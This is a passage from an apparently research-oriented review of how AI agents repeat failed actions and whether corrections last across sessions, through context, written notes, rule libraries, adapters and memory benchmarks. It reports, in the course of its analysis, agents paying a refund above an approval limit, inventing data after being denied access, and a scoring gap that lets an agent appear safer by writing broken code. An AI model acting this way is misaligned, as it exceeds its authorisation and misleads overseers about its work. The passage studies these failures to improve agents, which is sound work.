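Yang analyzes data from the company Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have been expected to solve 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context, and calculates that they make the agent 7.1 times as likely to make an error at each step.

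The formula reproduces Verdent's 81.2% almost exactly, but only because Yang used that number to calculate p₁. Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same shortfall. If an agent always solved 73% of the issues and had an 11% chance per attempt on the rest, it would solve 76% at first and 81% within three attempts, even if earlier failures did not hurt later attempts. In Yang's own comparison, an agent that started each retry afresh solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which may explain the Verdent gap as well. The case for clearing the context therefore rests mainly on the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀.

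### Mistakes the model was likely to make

Gumaan made the failed calls for his probability measurements by altering correct ones, whereas a working agent fails on calls it chose itself. Under greedy decoding, the models would not have written any of these altered calls unprompted, so the exact repeat rate started at 0%.

A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), tested both kinds of mistake. Eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters chose moves in Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With constructed mistakes, the failure record again made the failed move more likely on average, though the effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and one model showed the reverse. The effect came from illegal moves, while the average effect for legal moves that lost the game was indistinguishable from zero.

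The result depended heavily on how likely the model had initially been to play the move. The table gives the share of cases in which greedy decoding would produce the failed move.

| Model's initial probability of the move | Before the attempt | After a record that contains the move | After a description that omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

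Once the move was in the transcript, its probability hardly depended on how likely it had been before. Unlikely moves became more likely, and likely moves became less likely. Compared with the ordinary record, the description made the model less likely to repeat mistakes that had been unlikely at first, but more likely to repeat those that had been likely. Gumaan had not planned this analysis and has not repeated it with tool calls.

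For failed moves that ranked among a model's own top three choices, the ordinary record reduced the share the model would play from 66% to 32%. The record therefore discouraged the models' own mistakes but did not eliminate them. The earlier rise from 0.06 to 0.54 shows that a transcript can lead a model to make a mistake it would not otherwise have made, which is a danger when a researcher restores a recorded episode and has a different model continue it. The rise is weaker evidence about agents that keep repeating their own errors.

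When two of the models played whole games, the clean retry again performed worst. On average, 94% of failed moves under the clean retry repeated an earlier one, compared with 72% under the ordinary record. Blocking failed moves cut the repeat rate to 3%, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models chose other illegal moves instead.

Training also affects whether an agent repeats a failed action. Gumaan followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, through the published stages of its training. The failure record made failed moves more likely even in the base model, before any instruction training. Most of the effect disappeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The study covers only one model at one size, but its results are a reason not to assume that size alone determines whether an agent repeats itself.

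### Larger models

Within each model family in the first study, the larger model had a C closer to zero because it copied less. A straight line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against using it as a prediction.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all under greedy decoding. Their design also accounts for the fact that repeating a call can be correct, which a simple count of repeats misses. If the payment system is briefly unavailable, the agent should normally send the same refund request again, if the first one did not go through. If an argument is wrong, the agent should change it. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

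With ordinary transcripts, five of the first six models tested repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 98%. A general tendency to copy the last call would not produce the low rates in the other five.

Some large models also did worse when the failure was deleted. With the ordinary transcript, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases after errors that no retry could fix. Woo and colleagues then deleted the failed call and its error, and added a note to the user's original request. The note contained the error and a warning that retrying would not help. The model stopped in only 2% of these cases. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped in 100% of cases. The note's position also differed between these two versions, so the deletion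 may not fully explain the gap.

Inserting failures into real coding sessions allows a cleaner comparison, because the note came in a new message whether the failed call was kept or deleted. Qwen3.6-27B took the correct action in 57.8% of cases with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it deleted. A second model did so in 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions did far better than the ordinary transcript, which led to the correct action in about 22% of cases. There were only six sessions, and stricter scoring made the first difference uncertain too. Still, these results don't support deleting the failure as a general remedy for larger models.

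The note also helped a coding agent that needed data from a service it had no permission to use. With ordinary transcripts, the agent averaged 7.7 requests on Qwen3-8B and 3.8 on Qwen3-32B. In some runs it then invented the data. With the note in a new message, it sent one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

A 27-billion-parameter model can still repeat failed actions often if its harness manages the history badly. *MemArbiter* compared three ways of filling a 500-token memory section in the prompt of an agent doing simulated household tasks. When the section held the most recent events, the agent's next action repeated a failed one 80.8% of the time. Choosing past observations by matching words lowered this to 47.1%. The paper's own method, also called MemArbiter, lowered it to 26.7%. It sorts memories into goals, current state, constraints, past attempts and reference facts,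 then decides at each step which to show in full. Enlarging the section to 750 tokens did not help the most-recent-events method, whose rate was 82.8%.

These rates cover only tasks on which all three methods had at least one failure (29 tasks with the 500-token section and 32 with the 750-token one). The methods also differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which part of the prompt prevents repeats. When GPT-5.4 chose the actions, sorting the memories also raised the share of completed tasks, but the paper gives no repetition rates for that model.

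Evidence on leading commercial models is mostly indirect. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* examined question-answering agents that look up facts with tools.

In that 2026 paper, Gemini-3-Flash made the same call with identical arguments more than once in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time. When it planned further ahead, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. These figures include repeated calls whether or not the first one failed, so they don't measure how often the model repeated a failure.

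*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents using seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the point after which the agent never recovered and described what it mostly did from then on. In 15% of failed runs, the agent kept trying essentially the same approach for a median of 17 more steps, and these runs accounted for 29% of all steps wasted after that point. In another 24%, which a count of identical calls would miss, the agent kept changing its repairs but had misdiagnosed the problem.

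Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agent responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. This does not prove that responding causes success. The count for failed runs stops at the point of no recovery, which half of them reached by about step 12. Successful runs have no such point, so the agent has more time to respond. Easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to act on.

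*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, found a similar divide between models. The median model responded to 32.9% of error signals and corrected the faulty parameter in 6.6% of cases. Weaker models stayed in loops of identical calls, while the best models usually stopped repeating them.

No published test appears to compare the repeat rates of the most capable models of late 2026 with and without the failed call in the prompt. A researcher could run such a test without access to the models' internal probabilities. They could restore a run to the moment after one of the model's own failed calls, continue it several times with that call in the transcript and several times without it, and count the repeats separately for errors that warrant a retry and errors that do not.

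## Whether a correction lasts into later sessions

After the shop's agent finishes with the headphones and the session closes, the model can no longer copy the failed request. It also can't use the supervisor's message unless stored text or changed weights carry it over. Guo and colleagues measured how much of a correction lasts into later sessions, using coding agents and security flaws.

### Flaws that return

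The study consists of 14 chains of programming tasks covering 12 types of flaw. In one type, a program stores everything callers send it, so an attacker can exhaust its memory. Each chain starts with a task on which the agent wrote a working program that contains the flaw. The researchers show the agent the security tests it failed, without naming the flaw, and ask for a fix. The agent then works on zero, three or six tasks that involve other flaws. Finally, it gets two tasks where it could easily repeat the original flaw, one from the same family (a variant of the repaired problem) and one from another family.

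Three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, went through every chain. Their harnesses differ, but all three ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6. The agents fixed the flaw in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%), and only those cases continued.

In a new session, the agents wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. The difference, the avoidance gain, is 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The gain ranged from 5.2 points for Codex to −3.8 for Qwen Code.

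The table separates the two kinds of later task and adds two other arms. In one, the agent continued in the session that contained the fix. In the other, before the session closed, the researchers asked the agent to write down what it had learned. Each cell lists the violation rates after zero, three and six intervening tasks.

| Condition | Same task family | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix (baseline) | 36.7% | 18.3% |
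| New session | 35.6%, 35.8%, 30.6% | 21.7%, 18.9%, 17.8% |
| Same session | 13.9%, 17.1%, 15.4% | 20.0%, 24.0%, 25.1% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 13.9%, 15.6%, 16.7% |

The model could write the secure version. While the fix remained in the conversation, the failure rate on variants fell by about 20 points and was still low six tasks later. On other families, even keeping the full conversation did not measurably help.

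### Notes the agents did not write

None of the three agents recorded the fix, though all had their memory features switched on, and the researchers found no trace of it in any of the 36 later sessions. The new-session arm was therefore more or less a second run of the baseline, and any difference between their rates should be due to chance. Yet after six intervening tasks, the rate on variants was 6.1 points below the baseline, and the 95% interval for this reduction was entirely above zero. The gain is probably noise, which is a reason to be cautious about other gains of that size in the study.

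Whether an agent takes notes depends partly on its harness. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agents Cline and Gemini CLI rely on the model to write its own lasting instructions, while Codex extracts memories in a background process that doesn't depend on the model choosing to save them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that automatic notes are on by default in local sessions, but that the model skips anything it could work out from the code. The model might leave out a repaired flaw partly because the repair is visible in the code, but nobody has tested this explanation.

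Agents may also fail to consult existing notes. In a test described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had a memory store filled with facts relevant to its task, working tools to search it, and explicit guidance. It made no memory calls in 114 turns.

Guo and colleagues asked the agent for a note and told it that it would read the file at the start of every future task. The agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. On variants, asking for a note helped as much as keeping the whole conversation. The rates in the table include the eight cases without a note, so they probably understate how much a written note helps.

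The notes helped less on other families, where the gains ranged from 1.7 to 4.4 points and every interval included zero. This may be partly because 13 of the 28 notes tied the lesson to functions or fields of the repaired task, as if the shop's agent had written "ask before refunding order 1182". But the baseline on other families was only 18.3%, and 14 chains are too few to detect a gain of three or four points. The evidence is compatible with a small benefit or none.

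A preliminary study of 135 fixes pasted the failed code and its repair into the next session's prompt instead of using a note. On variants, this recovered about a third of the same-session benefit for Claude Code, half for Codex and two-thirds for Qwen Code. On other families, it raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 9 to 10 points for Codex and Claude Code, but lowered it from 60.0% to 50.9% for Qwen Code. Gumaan's small models tended to copy failed calls from their context, but this study included the correction with the failed code, and in most cases that helped.

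### Rules general enough to carry over, specific enough to use

An agent could start each session with published security advice instead of its own notes. Two models judged that a published OWASP principle directly addressed the flaw in most of the 27 later tasks (19 according to one model, 17 according to the other).

Guo and colleagues compared six kinds of advice, ranging from a general reminder to a description of the solution. General advice made little difference. The first kind to clearly lower the violation rate, from 27.5% to 16.7%, was the relevant principle restated for a class of code.

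For the program that stores everything, one relevant OWASP principle is "Validate data length." In the restated version, code that adds callers' data to a shared, long-lived store must limit the number of entries and the size of each, and must still store data within those limits. This version describes the situation in which to act, while an agent given only the original wording has to notice that the principle applies to the cache it is writing.

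Guo and colleagues then automated this restating. Their system starts with a library of published principles and runs the agent on 507 training tasks. It attributes each failure to a principle that was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict, then drafts a revision that covers a class of code without mentioning any training task. The revision enters the library only if new runs with and without it suggest that it helps, and if the share of working programs does not fall too far. When the agents had the finished library at the later task, they wrote the flaw in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% across both families when they had their own notes.

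The 11.5% is good evidence that the library helps, but weak evidence about whether a single correction lasts. The library came from 20 to 40 other tasks on each type of flaw and at least 35,600 runs per agent, and the fix at the start of the chain contributed nothing to it. An agent's own note, by contrast, came from one repair. The result suggests that text can carry security knowledge between sessions if someone does the work of refining it.

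In a second version of the test, the agents had the library from the first task onward. In 20 of the 42 cases, they wrote secure, working code in all five runs of that task, so there was nothing to correct. In 17 of the remaining 22 cases, the agent still wrote the flaw and fixed it, and there are comparable results without the library. The repeat rate in these 17 cases was 24.5% with the library and 32.0% without it. A smaller gain is to be expected here because the library had already failed to prevent the flaw once.

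The library also has drawbacks. It roughly doubled the text that an agent read per run. One learned principle about filling in templates was too broad and broke another kind of program, lowering Codex's share of working code there from 69% to 46%. In larger software projects, the library did not improve security. Of the working programs, 13.0% were secure with a library trained on such projects and 13.5% were secure without any advice. On 10 of the 30 project tasks that the researchers examined closely, Codex never opened a library document.

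### How much weight the study bears

The comparison between arms is sound in one important respect, because the baseline comes from the same later tasks. The results apply less widely than "three coding agents" suggests, because a different model might take notes without being asked or write more general ones. The chains also contained only single Python functions, and were chosen because every agent had got the first task in each one wrong.

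The scoring also counts broken programs as free of the flaw, so an agent can lower its violation rate by writing fewer working programs. Suppose half of an agent's programs work and 55% of those are insecure, which gives a violation rate of 27.5%. If a confusing note reduced the share of working programs to 40%, the rate would fall to 22% although the agent had learned nothing about security. On a separate set of test tasks, all three agents wrote working code at least as often with the library as without it, which is evidence against this explanation for the library's effect. The effect of the agents' own notes needs the same check.

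*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from other models. During a set of learning tasks, simulated users corrected agents about the users' working preferences. The agents then received new tasks without further corrections and could not change what they had stored. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated the preferences in 100% of applicable cases without memory and in 93.0% with Mem0, a widely used memory system that stores past interactions and retrieves those that seem relevant. Across three models and two benchmarks, Mem0 improved avoidance of violations by 2.7 to 16.7 points.

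The paper's own system, TellOnce, turns each correction into a rule with a stated scope. It also checks the agent's work against many of the rules and sends it back for revision, so its gains do not come from storing rules alone. Those gains ranged from 23.3 to 65.1 points, with similar scores on the tasks themselves. In a smaller experiment built from real users' corrections, agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 54.0% when they received the relevant rules as plain text, and 70.1% when checks accompanied the rules.

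The two studies differ in whether the agent could have avoided the failure before being corrected. A model has no way to predict that a particular user wants temporary files deleted, so the baseline failure rate can approach 100% and a stored correction can help a lot. Models can often avoid security flaws without a correction. The refund rule is closer to the user's preference, because a model couldn't have learned the $100 limit from its training.

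### Training a lesson into the weights

A correction stored in a model's weights needs no note and takes up no space in the prompt. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* presents Self-Direction, a method for storing corrections this way, and tests it mainly on Qwen3.6-27B.

After a failure, the system gives the model the task, a record of what it did and a coarse reason such as "wrong answer" or "out of steps". The model does not see the right answer or the hidden tests. It writes up to 24 short examples of the procedure it should have followed, and the system trains an adapter on them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone can load and remove without changing the rest of the model. Where a layer of the model normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, with the adapter it computes

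Wx + BAx

Training changes only B. W and A stay fixed, with A set to the 16 input directions to which W responds most strongly. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. B has at most about 0.02% as many weights as the model. Building one adapter took about eight minutes on one high-end processor, and most of that time was spent writing the examples.

The system files the adapter under a description of the task that produced it. After a later failure, it compares the new task's description with those on file and loads the adapter with the closest match, or trains a new one if no match is close enough. The agent then retries the task with the adapter. If the retry fails, the system removes the adapter and the unmodified model makes a last attempt.

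To test whether repairs last, the researchers presented each of the agent's 185 earlier mistakes three times. Both Self-Direction and plain retrying had up to two attempts each time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tasks solved | Retrying only | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 (22.7%) | 52 (28.1%) |
| At the first and second | 22 (11.9%) | 40 (21.6%) |
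| At all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

Plain retrying stored nothing, so luck and easier tasks account for the 42.9% of its repairs (18 of 42) that held to the third encounter. Self-Direction's 67.3% (35 of 52) should be compared with that rate. Most of the difference comes from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, where the number solved every time rose from 7 to 20 out of 101. On command-line tasks, it rose from 6 to 7 out of 44.

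Allowing a second attempt makes repairs look more durable than a single attempt would. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on any attempt has a 64% chance of solving it within two, so a lucky first repair would appear to hold at the next encounter 64% of the time. This raises the figures in both columns, but the comparison between them remains reasonably fair because both allow the same number of attempts. However, Self-Direction's second attempt runs on the unmodified model, so the stored lesson can't be the reason it succeeds. In the main GAIA experiment, the unmodified model accounted for 7 of the 28 recoveries.

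A more serious limitation is that, in ordinary use, every task starts on the unmodified model and the system loads an adapter only after a new failure. The researchers chose this order so that a lesson cannot harm performance on tasks the model already handles, but it also keeps the repeated-violation rate on first attempts at the baseline. The shop's agent would pay the second $140 refund without approval and only then load the lesson about approvals. Self-Direction helps an agent recover faster from a familiar mistake, but it would not stop a payment like this one. Faster recovery is valuable when someone can check the work and undo it, as with a wrong answer to a research question.

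### Text and weights compared

The same paper compared adapters with written lessons on GAIA. After an initial failure, the full method recovered 27.7% of tasks, while lessons collected in a shared text file recovered 18.1%. The adapters accounted for 20.8%, so part of the full method's lead may come from its extra attempt with the unmodified model. Each adapter was also made for one failure, whereas the file condensed lessons from many. When the researchers pooled the lessons in a single adapter, it recovered at most 16.7%.

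*No Time Like the Present* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of where information is stored, because it tested the same summaries in the prompt and in an adapter. An agent on a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 51.4% of tasks without summaries, 49.3% with them added to its prompt and 54.3% with them trained into an adapter. The paper's explanation is that the added text competes with the growing record of the task for the model's attention. The differences are small, and the experiment tested help during a task, not corrections from an earlier session.

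Storing facts in a model's weights can work better than retrieving them as text at first, but worse after many sessions. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users either as text to look up or in the weights of an adapter for each user. When the facts were fresh, the model answered 59.9% of questions correctly with the adapter and 47.8% with retrieved text. Eighty sessions later, it answered 32.4% correctly with the adapter and 40.1% with retrieved text. Retrieval became the more accurate method after roughly twenty sessions.

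The 59.9% came from training the model to give, without notes, the answers it would give with them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material reached 36.9%, less than any of the text methods. Even with the better training, the model tended to invent a value when asked about something the user had never mentioned, such as a salary, whereas a text search would find no entry. Rehearsing old answers slowed forgetting but also re-taught facts that had since changed, so an agent trained that way might keep relearning the $100 limit after the shop had raised it.

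A correction usually contains both a habit and a fact. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) found that adapters were better at reproducing a user's style and behaviour, retrieved text was better for facts, and neither was better overall. This suggests that the habit of asking before paying might be better stored in an adapter's weights and the current limit in a note, although nobody seems to have tested splitting a correction this way. A note is also more practical in some ways, because a supervisor can read it, edit it and move it to another model, while an adapter fits only the model it was trained on.

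If lessons are stored in separate adapters, the agent again has to find the right one. On GAIA, deliberately loading the least similar adapter recovered 9.6% of failures, less than retrying with no adapter. Automatic selection can also pick unhelpful adapters. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), three adapters accounted for about 72% of selections on a set of competition mathematics problems. When each was tested separately, one made no difference, another helped with a single problem and the third made results worse.

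### Five old failures, replayed

All these experiments caused failures deliberately. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) instead recorded 118 failures during six weeks of daily work by three agent tools in a personal repository, which held job applications, language study and deadlines. After the fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown. These counts cannot give a repeated-violation rate because nobody counted the opportunities to repeat a failure. In 57 cases, the fix also only corrected the affected document and left no lesson for the agent.

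The second part of the study properly compares runs with and without a fix. For each of five fixes, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before the fix, made a second copy with only that fix added, and ran the original task three times in each copy. The agent used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
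| Left outdated counts in documentation | Automatic check before saving changes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before saving changes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that deleted unsaved notes | Code that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

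Only the first row shows a gain, and with so few runs a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In the next three rows, the copies without the fix did equally well, so those rows are not evidence that the corrections lasted.

These results also do not prove that the fixes have become unnecessary. Both copies of the cover-letter task included a written ban on the dash, and no run got as far as trying the destructive command. Most of the original failures also occurred with other models, so the change of model could explain why they did not return, as could some detail missing from the reconstructed task.

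The fifth task gave a result only on other models, because Sonnet 5.5 followed a different rule in the repository and put the task off in favour of work with approaching deadlines. The older Sonnet 4.5 attempted the task and estimated at least twice the true time in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it.

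## Telling a remembered episode from a learned rule

Suppose the supervisor's correction reaches the next session, and the agent asks for approval before refunding a second pair of $140 headphones. The agent may have learned the $100 rule, or it may only have matched the case to a note about headphones. Repeating the case would not show which, so the test needs cases where an agent that knows the rule would act differently from one that only remembers the episode.

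### Four refunds

Three more refunds are enough for a basic test. A $300 sofa is above the limit but shares no surface details with the corrected case. A $60 pair of headphones shares those details but is below the limit. A $40 lamp is below the limit and shares none of the details.

| Agent | $140 headphones | $300 sofa | $60 headphones | $40 lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
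| Matches the episode | Asks | Pays | Asks | Pays |
| Learned the rule | Asks | Asks | Pays | Pays |
| Generally cautious | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Paying for the sofa without approval is a violation, while asking about the $60 headphones or the lamp is needless avoidance. The lamp helps identify an agent that has learned the rule but has also become wary of headphones, because that agent would ask about everything except the lamp.

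Real agents rarely give such clean patterns, so the researcher compares rates. One useful contrast is

S = share of sofa refunds sent for approval − share of $60 headphone refunds sent for approval

An agent that has learned the rule perfectly has an S of 100 points, and one that matches the episode has −100. S is zero for an agent that has learned nothing and for one that always asks. Like the repeat rate, S needs a baseline from a copy of the agent that never received the correction. Suppose that copy asks about 55% of the sofas and 10% of the $60 headphones, and the corrected agent asks about 70% and 40%. S falls from 45 to 30 because the correction raised the rate of asking by 30 points for headphones and only 15 for sofas. It made the agent more cautious mainly about headphones rather than large refunds, though the 70% rate for sofas could look like rule learning on its own.

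The uncorrected copy in this example already requests approval in more than half the sofa cases, because a model can learn in training that large payments often need approval. If it did so in nearly all of them, the sofa cases could not be used to detect any learning. A correction may also remind a model of a practice it learned in training without teaching it anything new. An odd rule, such as requiring approval only for refunds *below* $100, avoids much of this problem.

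The wording of the correction also affects what the test measures. "You needed my approval for this refund" fits a rule about headphones, large sums or all refunds, so an agent that then asks about every pair of headphones has made a reasonable guess. If the supervisor stated the rule in full, the sofa tests whether the agent can apply the rule rather than infer it. Passing the $300 sofa test is also weak evidence that the agent knows the limit, since an agent that believes the limit is $250 would pass. Refunds of $95 and $105 would check that. Each refund should go to a fresh copy of the agent, because its answer on one may influence the next.

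Even a perfect result doesn't show that the agent has stored the rule. An agent with only the headphones episode in memory could still infer the rule each time it reads the note. This may not matter to the shop until it moves the notes to a weaker model that can't make the inference.

### One relevant failure among unrelated ones

In the study by Guo and colleagues, tasks from the same family were like the headphones, and tasks from another family were like the sofa. In BenchTrace (May 2026), Huang and colleagues varied similarity more systematically and also varied how much the agent sees after the relevant failure.

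The benchmark contains 1,821 recorded episodes from six tasks, with labels on the failures that mattered most. In each test, the agent first receives one episode with a particular kind of failure, such as repeating an action after the game has warned against it. It may then receive four or nine more episodes without that kind of failure. The agent processes them all with its usual memory method, then has to continue another episode that the researchers cut off just before a failure of the same kind.

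The distance is the total number of episodes the agent receives before the test, which is 1, 5 or 10. Similarity also has three levels. In Jericho, a set of text adventure games, the relevant failure comes from the same episode used in the test, another attempt at the same game, or a different game.

The table gives the share of tests in which the agent avoided the failure. AlfWorld is a text-based household simulation.

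| Method | What it carries over | Jericho, Qwen3-32B | Jericho, GPT-4.1 | AlfWorld, Qwen3-32B | AlfWorld, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 30.1% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 18.5% |
| RAG | Past episodes, chosen by similarity | 29.0% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| ReMem | Past episodes that the model reviews and consolidates | 43.1% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| MemRL | Past episodes, chosen by estimated value | 31.8% | 29.6% | 28.5% | 35.8% |
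| Reflexion | Self-criticisms | 31.9% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 16.5% |
| EvoTest | Past episodes and a rewritten prompt | 38.1% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| AutoSkill | Written skills | 30.8% | 32.2% | 17.1% | 16.8% |

ReAct is the baseline. ReMem has the largest gain on Jericho with Qwen3-32B, at 13 points, but does slightly worse than no memory with GPT-4.1. Retrieving similar episodes does worse than no memory in all four columns, but better on the benchmark's other four tasks. The improvement is clearest in the grid-navigation task BabyAI, where retrieval raises avoidance from 24.0% to 40.5%.

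Avoidance was lower at distance 10 than at distance 1. When the relevant failure came from the tested episode itself, EvoTest's rate on Jericho fell from 48.1% at distance 1 to 16.7% at distance 10. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as other episodes pile up. However, the rate also fell from 23.3% to 8.3% for ReAct, which had no earlier lessons to forget, so the tests at distance 10 were probably harder. The six learning methods beat ReAct by an average of about 10 percentage points at distance 1 and 14 at distance 10. ReMem's rate barely changed, from 37.0% to 36.4%. The published percentages suggest that each figure at distance 10 rests on only about 8 to 12 tests, so these results are weak evidence for or against forgetting.

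When lessons were transferred to a different game, at distance 1, all six learning methods unexpectedly made less progress than ReAct, which achieved 23.9% of the possible score. AutoSkill avoided the failure most often, in 46.2% of tests compared with ReAct's 26.7%, yet it had the lowest score, 17.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents applying a lesson from one game too rigidly in another. In one of their examples, from a detective game, the agent's notes included instructions to go north from the chief's office and never to enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. A more general set of notes included advice to examine any object a character hands over and to avoid exits that had led to death.

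Diagnosing a failure correctly seems to help agents avoid repeating it. In a separate test, the two models read a recorded episode and had to judge whether it contained a failure, find the failure and explain it. Each got all three right in fewer than 30% of episodes. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of tests when the model had diagnosed the original failure correctly, and in 37.3% otherwise. But agents did slightly worse when the model had located the failure correctly (34.6%) than when it had not (39.6%). These are correlations, and some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid.

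The avoidance labels contain errors as well. The automatic rule agreed with the reference verdicts in 81.8% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.538 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The reference set left out 48 of the 180 sampled cases because a human judge and a language model disagreed about them, so accuracy on all cases may be lower. Labels were less reliable for failures of strategy (74.2%) than for single-step mistakes (88.6%).

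Both models date from spring 2025, so they are old as of late 2026. Newer models may diagnose failures better, so BenchTrace's method will probably stay useful longer than the percentages it reports.

### Rules that no model could know in advance

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *Learn2Play Bench*. To limit the help from knowledge gained in training, they wrote 20 text-based games with hidden rules that are new or contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays each game repeatedly and can discover such rules only from the results of its actions.

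In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes while the rule stays the same. For comparison, the researchers also had agents play those games with nothing changing. They measured how many points an agent's score rose per episode, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game.

| Agent | Same situation each time | Situation changes, rule stays |
|---|---|---|
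| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation stayed the same but second slowest when it changed, while Qwen 3.8 Max went from slowest to fastest. A researcher who only repeated identical cases would have ranked these models almost backwards. The comparison covers ten games (nine for Qwen) with three trials each, so small differences mean little. The harness also matters. All the agents in the table ran in OpenCode, but in OpenAI's own Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 2.51 points per episode in unchanging games and 2.71 in changing ones.

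The difference can appear in a game where the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes. In one logged run, GPT-5 Mini served the dish at the top of the menu at every banquet in three of the first five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. It had remembered where a good dish was, which was useless once the menu changed. Opus 5 compared accepted and rejected dishes, worked out a condition with five features, and applied it to new menus.

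These games still have no equivalent of the $60 headphones. An agent with a high score has probably found something that works in new situations, but it may not know exactly where the rule stops applying.

### Altering the memory

One way to test whether a stored correction caused an agent's behaviour is to edit the correction, since the behaviour alone cannot show this. If someone changed the shop agent's note to "get approval for refunds above $500", the agent should start refunding $300 sofas without asking, provided it relies on the note. If it still asks, it is relying on something else.

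*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on four memory systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. The researchers distinguished raw records of the actions and results in earlier successful attempts from condensed lessons, which summarise successes and failures as general advice. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, altered key details in them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

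On most tasks, emptying or replacing the raw records greatly reduced success, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. This held for models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and for newer commercial ones. Competition from raw records does not fully explain why the lessons' content mattered so little, because a similar result appeared in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols did almost no harm. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text in that place, whatever it contains.

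Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. Many lessons are vague or do not fit the task. Recent events in the current task also influence the models more than advice placed before it. And a model may already be able to do the task without the lessons. On two sets of 100 factual questions, an agent with its memory intact answered 62 and 48 correctly. When its memory was altered in various ways, it answered 63 to 65 correctly on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second.

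The results show which stored text an agent uses, but not what it has learned from that text. An agent that depends on a raw record may have extracted a rule from it or may be copying its steps. If an agent ignores a lesson, it may already know what the lesson contains. The raw records were also examples of success, whereas a correction starts from a failure. The main measure was success on whole tasks, which can stay level while a particular violation comes back. Researchers could learn more by combining the two methods, editing the limit in the note and then presenting all four refunds.

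### Keeping the record or the lesson

If agents use raw records more reliably than lessons, a harness might do better to keep the records and skip the lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives another reason to skip lessons, which it calls error reproduction. Suppose the shop's agent stores a false lesson that headphone refunds need approval. It then asks for approval every time, and its records fill up with approved headphone refunds. When it next draws lessons from those records, it may write the same false lesson again, even if someone has deleted the original.

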